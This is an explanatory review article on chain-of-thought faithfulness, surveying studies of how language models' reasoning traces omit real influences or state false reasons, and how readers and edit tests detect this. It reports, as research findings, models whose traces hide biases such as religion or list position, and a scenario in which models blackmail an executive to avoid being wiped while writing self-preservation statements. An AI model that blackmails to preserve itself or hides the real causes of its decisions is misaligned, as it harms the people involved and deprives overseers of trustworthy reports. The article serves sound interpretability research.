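# Detecting omitted and misrepresented reasoning in language models

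## What is the difference between leaving out a reason and giving a false one?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from everything before it. Many current models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm may write that it needs the third side, use Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, add up the sides and answer 30 cm.

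Writing out reasoning steps often improves a language model's answers. The steps also seem to show how the model reached its answer, and much research relies on that impression. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought and estimated that 21.7% of them base a central claim on the assumption that the written steps accurately describe the model's computation. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

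A model's reasoning trace can give a false reason, meaning one that did not drive the answer, or it can leave out a reason that did. An investigator can test a false reason because it is stated in the trace, but has to guess what an omitted reason might be before testing for it.

### Why the steps need not produce the answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model's answer may not depend on the steps written before it. They cut traces short and had the model answer from what was left. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems. They use the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that come after the conclusion is already certain.

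Cutting a trace short is an intervention: the experimenter changes one thing and observes what else changes. Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small models choose whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could predict the choice from the activations before the model had written any of its trace. The researchers then pushed the activations towards calling a tool. In one case, the user wanted to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model declined, but the altered one wrote a trace concluding that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did that. The trace contains a weak argument for the action but doesn't mention the intervention that caused it.

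How common this is depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy recall questions they could read a model's final answer from its activations long before the trace revealed it. On hard science questions the gap was much smaller, which suggests that the model was using the written steps to reach its answer.

A post-hoc trace can still be true, as Lanham and colleagues noted. Suppose a model used the Pythagorean theorem to reach 30 cm before writing anything, and then wrote out that reasoning. The text correctly describes where the answer came from, even though it did nothing to produce it. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written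 reasoning. Omission and misrepresentation are failures of explanatory faithfulness, though the evidence for them often comes from experiments on causal dependence.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses explanations of language software in general. The paper defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and distinguishes it from a plausible explanation, which people find convincing. An explanation can easily be one without the other, and the harmful case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual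 reasoning.

A test of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinion of an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The test should also ignore whether the model's answer is correct, since mistakes have causes just as successes do. A trace may accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer, or leave out part of how it reached a right one. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right total. The trace does not record the correction.

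Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation doesn't match the process, and one counterexample is much easier to produce than a proof covering all inputs. Barez and colleagues likewise do not expect a trace to describe every internal computation. They require it to identify all the causally important factors and to describe correctly how these guide the decision, and a trace can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

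### Two lists and a loan

Omission occurs when the trace does not report an influence on the answer as a reason. An influence is anything in the input or the model that, when changed, changes the answer or its probability. Misrepresentation occurs when a step stated in the trace gives a false account of how the model reached the answer.

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and the model rejects an application from Samira Haddad. Her file shows two missed payments last year and debts that take up 31% of her income. Someone then reruns the decision many times, changing one detail at a time. The model approves the loan when the payment record is clean, and also when the name is changed to Emily Clark. Changing the debts to 15% or 45% of income doesn't affect even the probability of rejection. The influences on the decision are therefore the missed payments and the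 name.

An accurate trace would cite the missed payments and state that the name counted against her. A trace can be faithful even when the reasons it gives are bad. A second trace might cite both of these reasons and add that debts at 31% of income are too high. This misrepresents the decision, because the debt ratio played no part in it. The 31% figure is correct, so checking the trace against her file would not reveal the problem. A third trace might cite only the missed payments and explain that they cast doubt on repayment. Everything in it is true, but it omits the name.

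Nothing prevents a trace from failing in both ways, as the last row here does:

| Reasons that the trace reports | False reason | Missing influence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, name | none | none |
| Missed payments, name, debt ratio | debt ratio | none |
| Missed payments | none | name |
| Missed payments, debt ratio | debt ratio | name |

A model could not become faithful by mentioning everything. Siegel and colleagues observe that an explanation that repeats the whole input word for word omits nothing in it but gives the reader no information about what mattered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea as a training goal, that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if the factor changes the decision.

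It can be unclear what belongs on either list. An influence can be strong or weak, and a yes-or-no answer hides the difference. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, an edit that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% flips the decision, while a much larger move from 1% to 49% does not. A study also has to define what counts as reporting a factor. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) requires that the trace cite the factor as a justification, so copying "Name: Samira Haddad" from the form would not count, but dismissing the name as "not a factor" would. That is odd, because a trace that denies a real influence both gives a false account of the decision and fails to report the influence.

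Arcuschin and colleagues tested a real counterpart to the loan story by giving Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one version and approved the other. In the trace for the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while in the trace for the approval, it judged that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither trace cited religion. Over 2,500 applications, the effect was small. Applicants from minority religions won approval 3.7 percentage points more often, and the traces cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. This is good evidence of omission, but it leaves open whether the remarks about debt were false, because the ratio may well have influenced both decisions. Testing this would require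 varying the ratio.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that more probably both leaves out a reason and gives a false one. The small model Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first, in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its trace was that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. That is about the rate expected if it picked two shows at random, so the show's fame seems to have had no effect there. This doesn't quite prove that fame was irrelevant when the show was listed first, but list position clearly mattered, and the trace doesn't mention it.

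Karvonen and colleagues also report a case in which the model usually gave no reason, true or false. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but in 29 of 30 responses the model portrayed him as the peace-seeking historical figure. In 27 of the 30 traces, the model wrote nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking portrayal appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers have not traditionally classed such a case as unfaithful, because the model doesn't state an incorrect cause. It is still an omission under the definition used here.

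### A gap in the argument and a missing cause

The word "omission" has a second use in this literature, and confusing the two would mean misreading much of the evidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether readers notice flaws in a model's moral reasoning, uses it for skipped premises or steps of inference. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, measure something similar that they call coverage, meaning whether the essential intermediate inferences are present. They made their test cases by deleting steps from mathematical solutions that human annotators had approved. They note that measuring coverage differs from testing whether a trace matches a model's internal computation.

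These studies remove a piece of an argument. Suppose the loan trace read, "She missed two payments last year. Therefore the bank's rules forbid the loan." A careful reader will notice that a rule about missed payments is missing and can say roughly where it belongs. Adding the rule completes the argument, but the trace still doesn't mention the name. Filling a gap in the argument does not reveal a missing cause, because the argument doesn't depend on that cause. A trace may also skip a step too obvious to need stating and still report every influence on the decision.

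So a high score for spotting deleted steps says little about anyone's chance of spotting an unmentioned name.

Researchers disagree about how much an unmentioned cause should count against a trace. They often test for one by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling every trace that omits the hint unfaithful. They argue that a trace has to leave things out because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences, so the test may be detecting incompleteness instead. This is a good reason not to treat all omissions alike, and it fits the view that faithfulness comes in degrees. It is a weaker defense when the omitted factor was decisive. If an applicant's name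 reversed a decision and the trace leaves it out, the applicant is no better off because the rest of the trace is accurate. Barez and colleagues require only that a trace include the critical factors, so much of the disagreement is about which factors are critical.

### Why omissions may be harder to find

The two lists suggest that false reasons may be easier to detect than omitted ones. A trace contains a finite number of statements, so an investigator who suspects a false reason can alter each in turn and see whether the answer changes. In the loan example, the investigator would test the debt ratio by the third check at the latest. When the trace cites only the missed payments, the procedure ends after one check, and the stated reason passes because altering it changes the answer. The investigator then has no basis in the trace for testing the name next rather than the postcode, the employer,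 the order of the fields or the applicant's spelling. The set of possible influences has no obvious end, and some lie outside the application, such as a pattern the model has memorised. Barez and colleagues hold that when such a shortcut leaves a coherent trace, only methods that look inside the model will detect it.

The consequences also differ. An auditor looking for discrimination can still find the name in a trace that adds an irrelevant debt ratio, but not in a trace that leaves the name out.

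This remains a hypothesis for now, partly because going through a page item by item is only as reliable as the check applied to each item. Checks have a false positive rate, the share of sound cases they wrongly flag. Mittal and Arike had language models judge whether single steps followed from the text before them. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the steps they had corrupted but also rejected 29.6% of the sound ones. The lowest false positive rate among their three judges was 10.4%, which would still produce more than one false alarm on average over a sound trace of 13 steps, the median length in their collection. There may also be cases that a whole class of tests cannot settle. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) proved in *SIFT* that observing responses to interventions cannot separate a faithful mechanism from one where the trace merely accompanies the answer, if both respond identically.

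Once an investigator suspects a problem, however, an omitted reason can be easier to test than a false one. To test whether the name affected the answer, the investigator can change it and run the model again. A stated inference often has no counterpart in the input to change, so the investigator has to edit the trace itself. The model may then correct the edit without mentioning it, as it did with the hypotenuse of 16.

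## Can a reader spot either failure from the text alone?

The easiest way to check a trace is to read it. An experimenter can also edit the steps and rerun the model, but most readers have only the input, the trace and the answer. Two groups of researchers tested how much such readers notice by planting known flaws in sound traces and asking people or other models to find them. In both experiments, "omission" means a missing step in the argument, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether readers can spot a cause of the answer that the trace doesn't mention.

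### People reading moral arguments

Park and colleagues recruited 800 people online. Each saw one image, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step argument about whether the conduct was morally acceptable. The researchers used 400 situations and prepared each with two verdicts, one that matched the label in their source collection and one that didn't. They left some arguments unaltered and planted flaws in others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict relied on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed the meaning of a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

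Each participant then judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They said yes for 39.4% of traces with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with a hallucination. They also said yes for 15.5% of clean traces, so they would have flagged some of the flawed traces even without the errors. Subtracting this false-alarm rate leaves 24 percentage points for omissions, 54 for contradictions and 51 for hallucinations.

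Participants wrongly flagged 4% of clean traces when the verdict matched the label and 27% when it didn't, so some of them probably reported an error because they disagreed with the conclusion. This doesn't explain why they caught contradictions more often than omissions. Subtracting the false alarm rates from the detection rates leaves 27 percentage points for omissions and 51 for contradictions when the verdict matched the label, and 21 and 55 when it didn't.

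The wording of the question is a more serious worry, because a missing premise isn't obviously a "factual or logical error". A participant might notice the skipped step, think it too obvious to need stating, and answer no. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the rate for omissions. They never asked participants directly about missing steps, so we can't tell from the human data how much of the gap comes from the wording.

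Participants who missed a flaw rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 for clean traces, while those who reported one gave 1.99. Participants also reported fewer errors when the researchers added words such as "definitely" and "obvious", and the drop was largest for omissions.

### How much depends on the question

Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations. Their answers on omissions also varied when the question was repeated. When the researchers asked the verifier five times about each of 50 traces with an omission, it caught the flaw in 28.4% of the calls and never caught it in 58% of the traces, whereas it caught every contradiction every time.

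With models, the researchers did vary the question:

| What the model had to do | Clean traces flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Identify any of the three flaws, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| The same, and check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

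When the question defined the flaws, omission detection rose from 11 to 59 points above the false alarm rate, and contradiction detection rose from 55 to 78. The gap between them shrank from 44 points to 19, so more than half of the original gap came from how the question was worded. Telling the model to look for a missing premise made results worse overall, because it then flagged half of the clean traces. Park and colleagues point out that what a verifier catches depends partly on whether the person asking already suspects that kind of error.

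GPT-5.2 also labeled unedited traces that the six models had written for 200 situations. Omissions were the most frequent flaw, appearing in roughly 56–68% of the traces. That range is hard to reconcile with another check in the paper, which found an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own traces. The higher figures may be shares of the flawed traces only. Even the 23% is doubtful, since the same labeling prompt flagged 20% of traces that people had verified as clean, although two annotators agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample. The paper is better evidence that omissions are more common than other flaws than of how often they occur.

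### Models reading mathematics

Mathematics leaves less room than moral argument for debate about whether a step follows. Mittal and Arike started from 450 human-approved solutions. In each, a model rewrote one middle step so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three other models then acted as judges and looked for the error. In one task, the judge saw the solution up to a given step and had to judge whether that step followed. In another, it saw the whole solution and had to identify the wrong step, if there was one.

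| Judge | Given step: caught | Given step: false alarms | Whole solution: caught | Whole solution: false alarms | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges did well when they knew which step to check. Given the whole solution, they reported an error in about nine out of ten corrupted cases, but they also reported errors in 40–55% of the sound solutions. A false step in the text is therefore much easier to identify reliably when someone checks the steps one at a time. The corrupted steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught, which suggests that false steps in ordinary prose would be harder to catch.

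For omissions, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps in solutions and had the judges rate from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning was present. A score of 3 means that most, but not all, of the relevant steps are there. The average scores were between 3.75 and 3.90 with 10% deleted, and fell by less than a point with 70% deleted, to 2.95 for GPT-4.1, 3.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 for o4-mini.

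This looks worse than it is, partly because the percentages apply only to the middle of each solution. In a solution of median length, 13 steps, eight steps count as the middle and the heaviest deletion removes six. That leaves seven of the 13, which is literally "most". The deletions were also random, so some of the lost steps may be easy to infer. For example, a solution that goes straight from Pythagoras's theorem to a third side of 13 cm loses little without the line 5² + 12² = 169.

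The claim that the judges were too generous therefore depends on the reference scores, which averaged 2.17 at the heaviest deletion. GPT-4.1 assigned them using the same scoring guide, but it also saw the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. Since GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges, the comparison might have favored it. Mittal and Arike answer that o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level of deletion. That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't show that the reference scores are right, and a rater with a list of deleted steps may well mark down trivial losses. But GPT-4.1 scored the same solutions 0.78 points lower when it could see what had been deleted, so it either missed losses without the list or overcounted them with it.

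These results don't measure how much harder omissions are to detect than false steps, because a yes-or-no verdict on a given step and a 0-to-4 rating of a whole solution have no common scale. The judges also never rated the intact solutions, so there is no false alarm rate to subtract from the coverage results.

### The same task for both flaws

Studies of other kinds of text offer a fairer comparison. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on clinical notes, which AI tools now draft from recordings of medical consultations. Each test pair contained a clean note and a copy with a fact missing, added or altered. A judge read the consultation transcript and assessed both notes. Its score was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed copy worse, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the judge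 scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 on missing ones. Extra reasoning raised one version's score on missing facts from 0.57 to 0.67, but its scores on added and altered facts also rose, so the gap remained.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar gap when GPT-5.1 reviewed answer keys. Each key was supposed to list every word that met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, and the model could see all 15 candidates. It removed 94% of the wrong words that the researchers had planted and restored 64% of the right ones they had deleted. But it also removed words from 64% of the keys that were already correct and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these unnecessary edits leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point result could be due to chance.

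Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reviewer having to think of a missing entry before testing it, as with omitted reasons. This explanation is convincing when the possibilities are open-ended, but it explains less about their own test, because the model could have checked each of the 15 words.

Models can struggle to find omissions even when they have the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a text and an edited copy and asked what had changed. On a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, three models scored about 99.5% at finding lines added to poems but between 30% and 74% at listing deleted lines. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism causes the difficulty, because it relates each piece of text to the others and a deleted line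 leaves nothing to relate to. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

The evidence on human readers is mixed. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. Park and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, found a gap between the two, though the readers, texts and questions all differed.

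Changing the procedure can even make models better at finding missing facts than added or altered ones. When Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note, it scored 0.80 on missing facts and 0.66 on added or altered ones. The best method they tried caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission when it had no clean copy for comparison, at a false positive rate of 6.2%. Even so, the higher score on missing facts suggests that much of the difficulty in finding omissions comes from not having a list of what should be there. Someone checking a mathematical solution can make such a list by solving the problem, but doing so would not tell them what influenced the model.

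### Why a missing cause may leave no gap

Each of these omissions leaves a text incomplete by a standard that a reader could in principle consult, such as a transcript, a poem, a rule about words, or the requirements of a proof. The trace in the loan example leaves out the applicant's name but is complete by any such standard. A careful loan officer who worked through the file might write the same trace.

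Deleting a step also tends to disrupt the text around it. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues look for hidden reasoning by assuming that the steps after a gap will be harder for a small model to predict, and they report promising results on randomly deleted steps. But a model that writes a fluent argument without mentioning the name may cause no such disruption.

A reader can sometimes tell that a cause is missing. In the "Baby Shark" experiment, the weak argument for changing the volume might make a reader suspect another cause, but nothing in the trace would point to the altered activations. Reading is more useful when someone already suspects a particular influence, such as a known hint, and can check whether the trace mentions it.

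A false reason may leave no sign either. The contradictions and hallucinations in Park and colleagues' traces conflicted with other sentences or with the image, but the irrelevant debt ratio in the loan example doesn't conflict with anything. Readers who are good at catching false statements may therefore still miss true statements that the model didn't use.

Some direct evidence suggests that readers struggle to see which steps mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces for simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Eighty people then tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test is narrow because it measures a change in one later sentence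 rather than in the answer. In one example, the correct choice was the model's remark that it would break the problem down step by step. Few readers would consider that a reason, and removing it may have changed only the order in which the model wrote things down.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests this more directly. Seven models either solved math problems or were given the correct answer and told to justify it. Both kinds of trace ended in the same correct answer, but a trace written to justify a supplied answer misrepresents where the answer came from. For five of the models, classifiers that used only surface features of the text could barely tell the two kinds apart. For the other two, the text contained partial signs, and classifiers with access to the activations did better on both. A classifier limited to surface features is a poor substitute for a careful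 reader, so these results don't prove that a careful reader would fail.

Testing readers on naturally occurring cases would avoid the artificial flaws, and *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is a step toward such a test. It collects real traces from four models, has people label which are unfaithful, and tests several detection methods, including model judges, against those labels. But if the annotators judge from the text, they will miss any cause that leaves no sign there, and a model judge that misses the same cause will be scored as correct.

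## How do edits to the written steps expose a false or idle step?

An experimenter who can rerun a model can use an edit test instead of judging a stated step by how it reads. They delete or change the step, have the model answer again, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step is idle.

A written step can be idle, factually wrong, or misleading about where the answer came from. Each verdict needs different evidence, and edit tests are mainly good at finding idle steps. In the triangle example, steps written after the model has already reached 30 cm can be idle but true. Another model might write that the third side is 14 cm instead of 13 cm and use that wrong length to get an answer of 31 cm. Or a model might remember the perimeter from its training and write out the theorem anyway, in which case the arithmetic is correct but the step misreports the source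 of the answer.

### Four tests from 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran four edit tests that later studies still use as a starting point. Their main model, which had 175 billion parameters, answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged four sentences, and each sentence counted as a step.

The simplest edit is truncation. The researchers kept none of each trace's sentences, then the first, then the first two, and so on, and measured how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full trace. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three were probably post-hoc.

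In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued the trace from there. One question stated that 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the inserted sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%. Like truncation, this test is meant to detect post-hoc reasoning. If the answer stays the same despite the mistake, the model may have been ignoring the step. The second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so some answers may have stayed the same only because the edit was poor.

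Paraphrasing tests whether a model encodes useful information in its wording or punctuation, where a human reader would miss it. The researchers had another model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, then had the original model continue from the reworded text. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the original wording carried information beyond its plain meaning.

The filler test replaced the whole trace with strings of dots. A model performs some computation for every piece of text it processes, so even meaningless text allows more computation. If dots raised accuracy as much as written steps did, the benefit of the steps might come from computation that they don't describe.

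### The area over the curve

For truncation and mistakes, Lanham and colleagues condensed the results into a score called the area over the curve. Suppose a model writes 100 traces of four steps each, and truncation gives these invented results:

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full trace | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Straight lines join these points on a graph whose horizontal axis shows the share of the trace kept. The four segments have average heights of 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%, so the area under the line is 0.70 and the area above it, which is the score, is 0.30. If the steps never changed the answer, the line would stay at 100% and the score would be 0. A higher score means that the answer depends more on the steps. For mistakes, the horizontal axis shows how much of the trace comes before the error.

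The scores varied widely between question sets, as these four show:

| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

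The low scores on ARC Easy are unsurprising, because the model could already answer 96% of those questions without a trace. They don't show that its traces misdescribed its reasoning. On LogiQA, by contrast, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion did.

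Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every set. Filler didn't raise accuracy at any length and slightly lowered it on two sets. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither hidden wording nor extra computation alone explained why traces helped.

The filler result no longer holds for newer models. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on competition math problems that it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a larger gain for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots before answering, and to 45.8% when it counted instead.

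These gains show that some models can do useful work that their text doesn't record, but not that any particular written step is idle. Filler can also change a model's behavior in other ways. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Qwen model scored about 91% on four-digit multiplication. Fibonacci numbers as filler raised this by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits cut it to almost zero, a drop that a lack of room for computation can't explain.

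### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer is the main evidence that a step is idle, but it can also result from redundancy. Deleting "the third side is 13 cm" may not change the answer if the next line reads "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", and deleting only the next line may not change it either. Each line looks idle when tested alone, although the model might fail if both were deleted. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering one step at a time, with the rest of the trace left intact, had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to the model recovering the answer from other steps.

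Another cause is self-correction. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted one wrong step, removed everything after it, and made the model continue. The model sometimes followed the wrong step to a wrong answer, sometimes pointed out the error and fixed it, and sometimes carried on correctly without comment. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has not ignored the step, but a test that records only the final answer would count the step as idle.

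Self-correction was hard to tell from silent recovery. Jia and Mu had a language model classify the continuations that avoided a wrong answer, using four versions of the instructions, and the share labeled as silent recovery ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, so people can make the distinction, but the judge model used for the main results counted too many cases as self-correction. The number of wrong answers is a safer measure because it didn't depend on the judge's instructions.

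For the small model Gemma-2-9B, the inserted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The mistakes were numerical in the first set and in words in the other two, so Jia and Mu also tried numerical mistakes on multistep arithmetic, where the rate was 64.5%. These results agree with Lanham and colleagues' finding that written steps matter more on questions that are hard for the model. Jia and Mu point out that even silent recovery doesn't make a trace inaccurate, because a post-hoc trace can be true.

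### Removing an idea that comes back

After a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same idea in other words as it continues, because the question and the earlier steps that led to the idea are still there. The answer then stays the same even if the idea was essential.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly resampled reasoning traces to see whether a removed idea came back. They cut a trace just before the target sentence, had the model write a new continuation, and searched it for the sentence closest in meaning to the removed one. If the match was close enough, they cut the new trace at that point and resampled again. They define an idea's resilience as the number of rounds it survives. To measure the target sentence's effect, they compared the model's final actions when the sentence was present with those in continuations where the idea never came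 back.

They applied this to a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. Alex reads in company emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their traces often contain sentences like "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take for the motive.

For each of four models, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them also made almost no difference to what the models did (about 0.001–0.003 on a scale where 0 means identical outcomes). Sentences that set out a plan, such as sending Kyle an email about the affair, had a larger effect. With only one round of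 resampling, every kind of sentence had appeared to have a roughly similar effect.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are mostly post-hoc rationalizations. The experiment is good evidence that the sentences were idle, but weaker evidence that they were false. After the sentence "My primary goal is survival" is removed, the emails still contain the threat that the model will be wiped, and the model may respond to that threat whether or not it writes about it. In that case, the sentence would be accurate but idle. Macar and colleagues accept that their null result doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a part. Testing that would require changing the emails.

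### Edits the model would not have written

The source of an edit matters too. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten or came from other traces. For others, the researchers sampled the model at the insertion point in the trace until it produced a sentence with the right meaning. They call these sentences on-policy because the model could plausibly have written them there.

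Handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. In the nearby text, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten insertions but only 11.4% of the on-policy ones, which may explain the difference. An out-of-place remark such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" is easy to ignore, whereas "However, that's speculative", written in response to a specific plan, is more likely to change what comes next. A small effect from a handwritten edit may therefore reflect a poor edit rather than an idle step.

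This may apply less to mathematics, where the model ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten insertions and 32.3% of the on-policy ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. If so, the older mistake tests are probably more reliable on arithmetic than on decisions.

### When the answer changes

An edit may change the answer even if the model didn't rely on the original step. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoS* that truncation and inserted mistakes both change the information available to the model, so the model may be reacting to the missing or false information. They instead shuffle the steps without changing their content and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes.

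Yu and colleagues also used these scores as training rewards for a small model. Rewarding the older scores led to less informative traces and less self-correction, which is plausible because a model that never catches an inserted mistake will get a high mistake score. Models trained with the shuffling score acknowledged a hint in 34.0% of the cases where it had changed their answer, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative. But shuffling could give a low score to steps that the model used. For example, if a trace lists three prices and then adds them up, the order of the prices hardly matters.

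In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tried to measure how much text edits overstate a model's reliance on its steps. They used puzzles about made-up words in which each step looks up the result of the one before. Changing a word in a step's text led the small model Qwen3-4B to the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases. Replacing only the word's activations and leaving the text unchanged did so in 76.9%. One explanation for the gap is that the model rereads the edited text and follows it, even where it would otherwise have relied on something else.

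The gap may be smaller than it looks, because replacing activations probably misses some real dependence. When the researchers replaced the activations for the original fact in the prompt, the model's answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, even though the model had no other source for that fact.

### Making the model forget a step

All of these edits leave the model's parameters unchanged. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that this is a basic flaw, because a model can still recall a fact deleted from its trace. They instead changed the parameters, using a technique called unlearning. For each step in turn, they trained the model to assign lower probability to that step's main words, then had it answer the question without writing a trace. If the answer changed, they took the step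 to reflect knowledge that the model had used.

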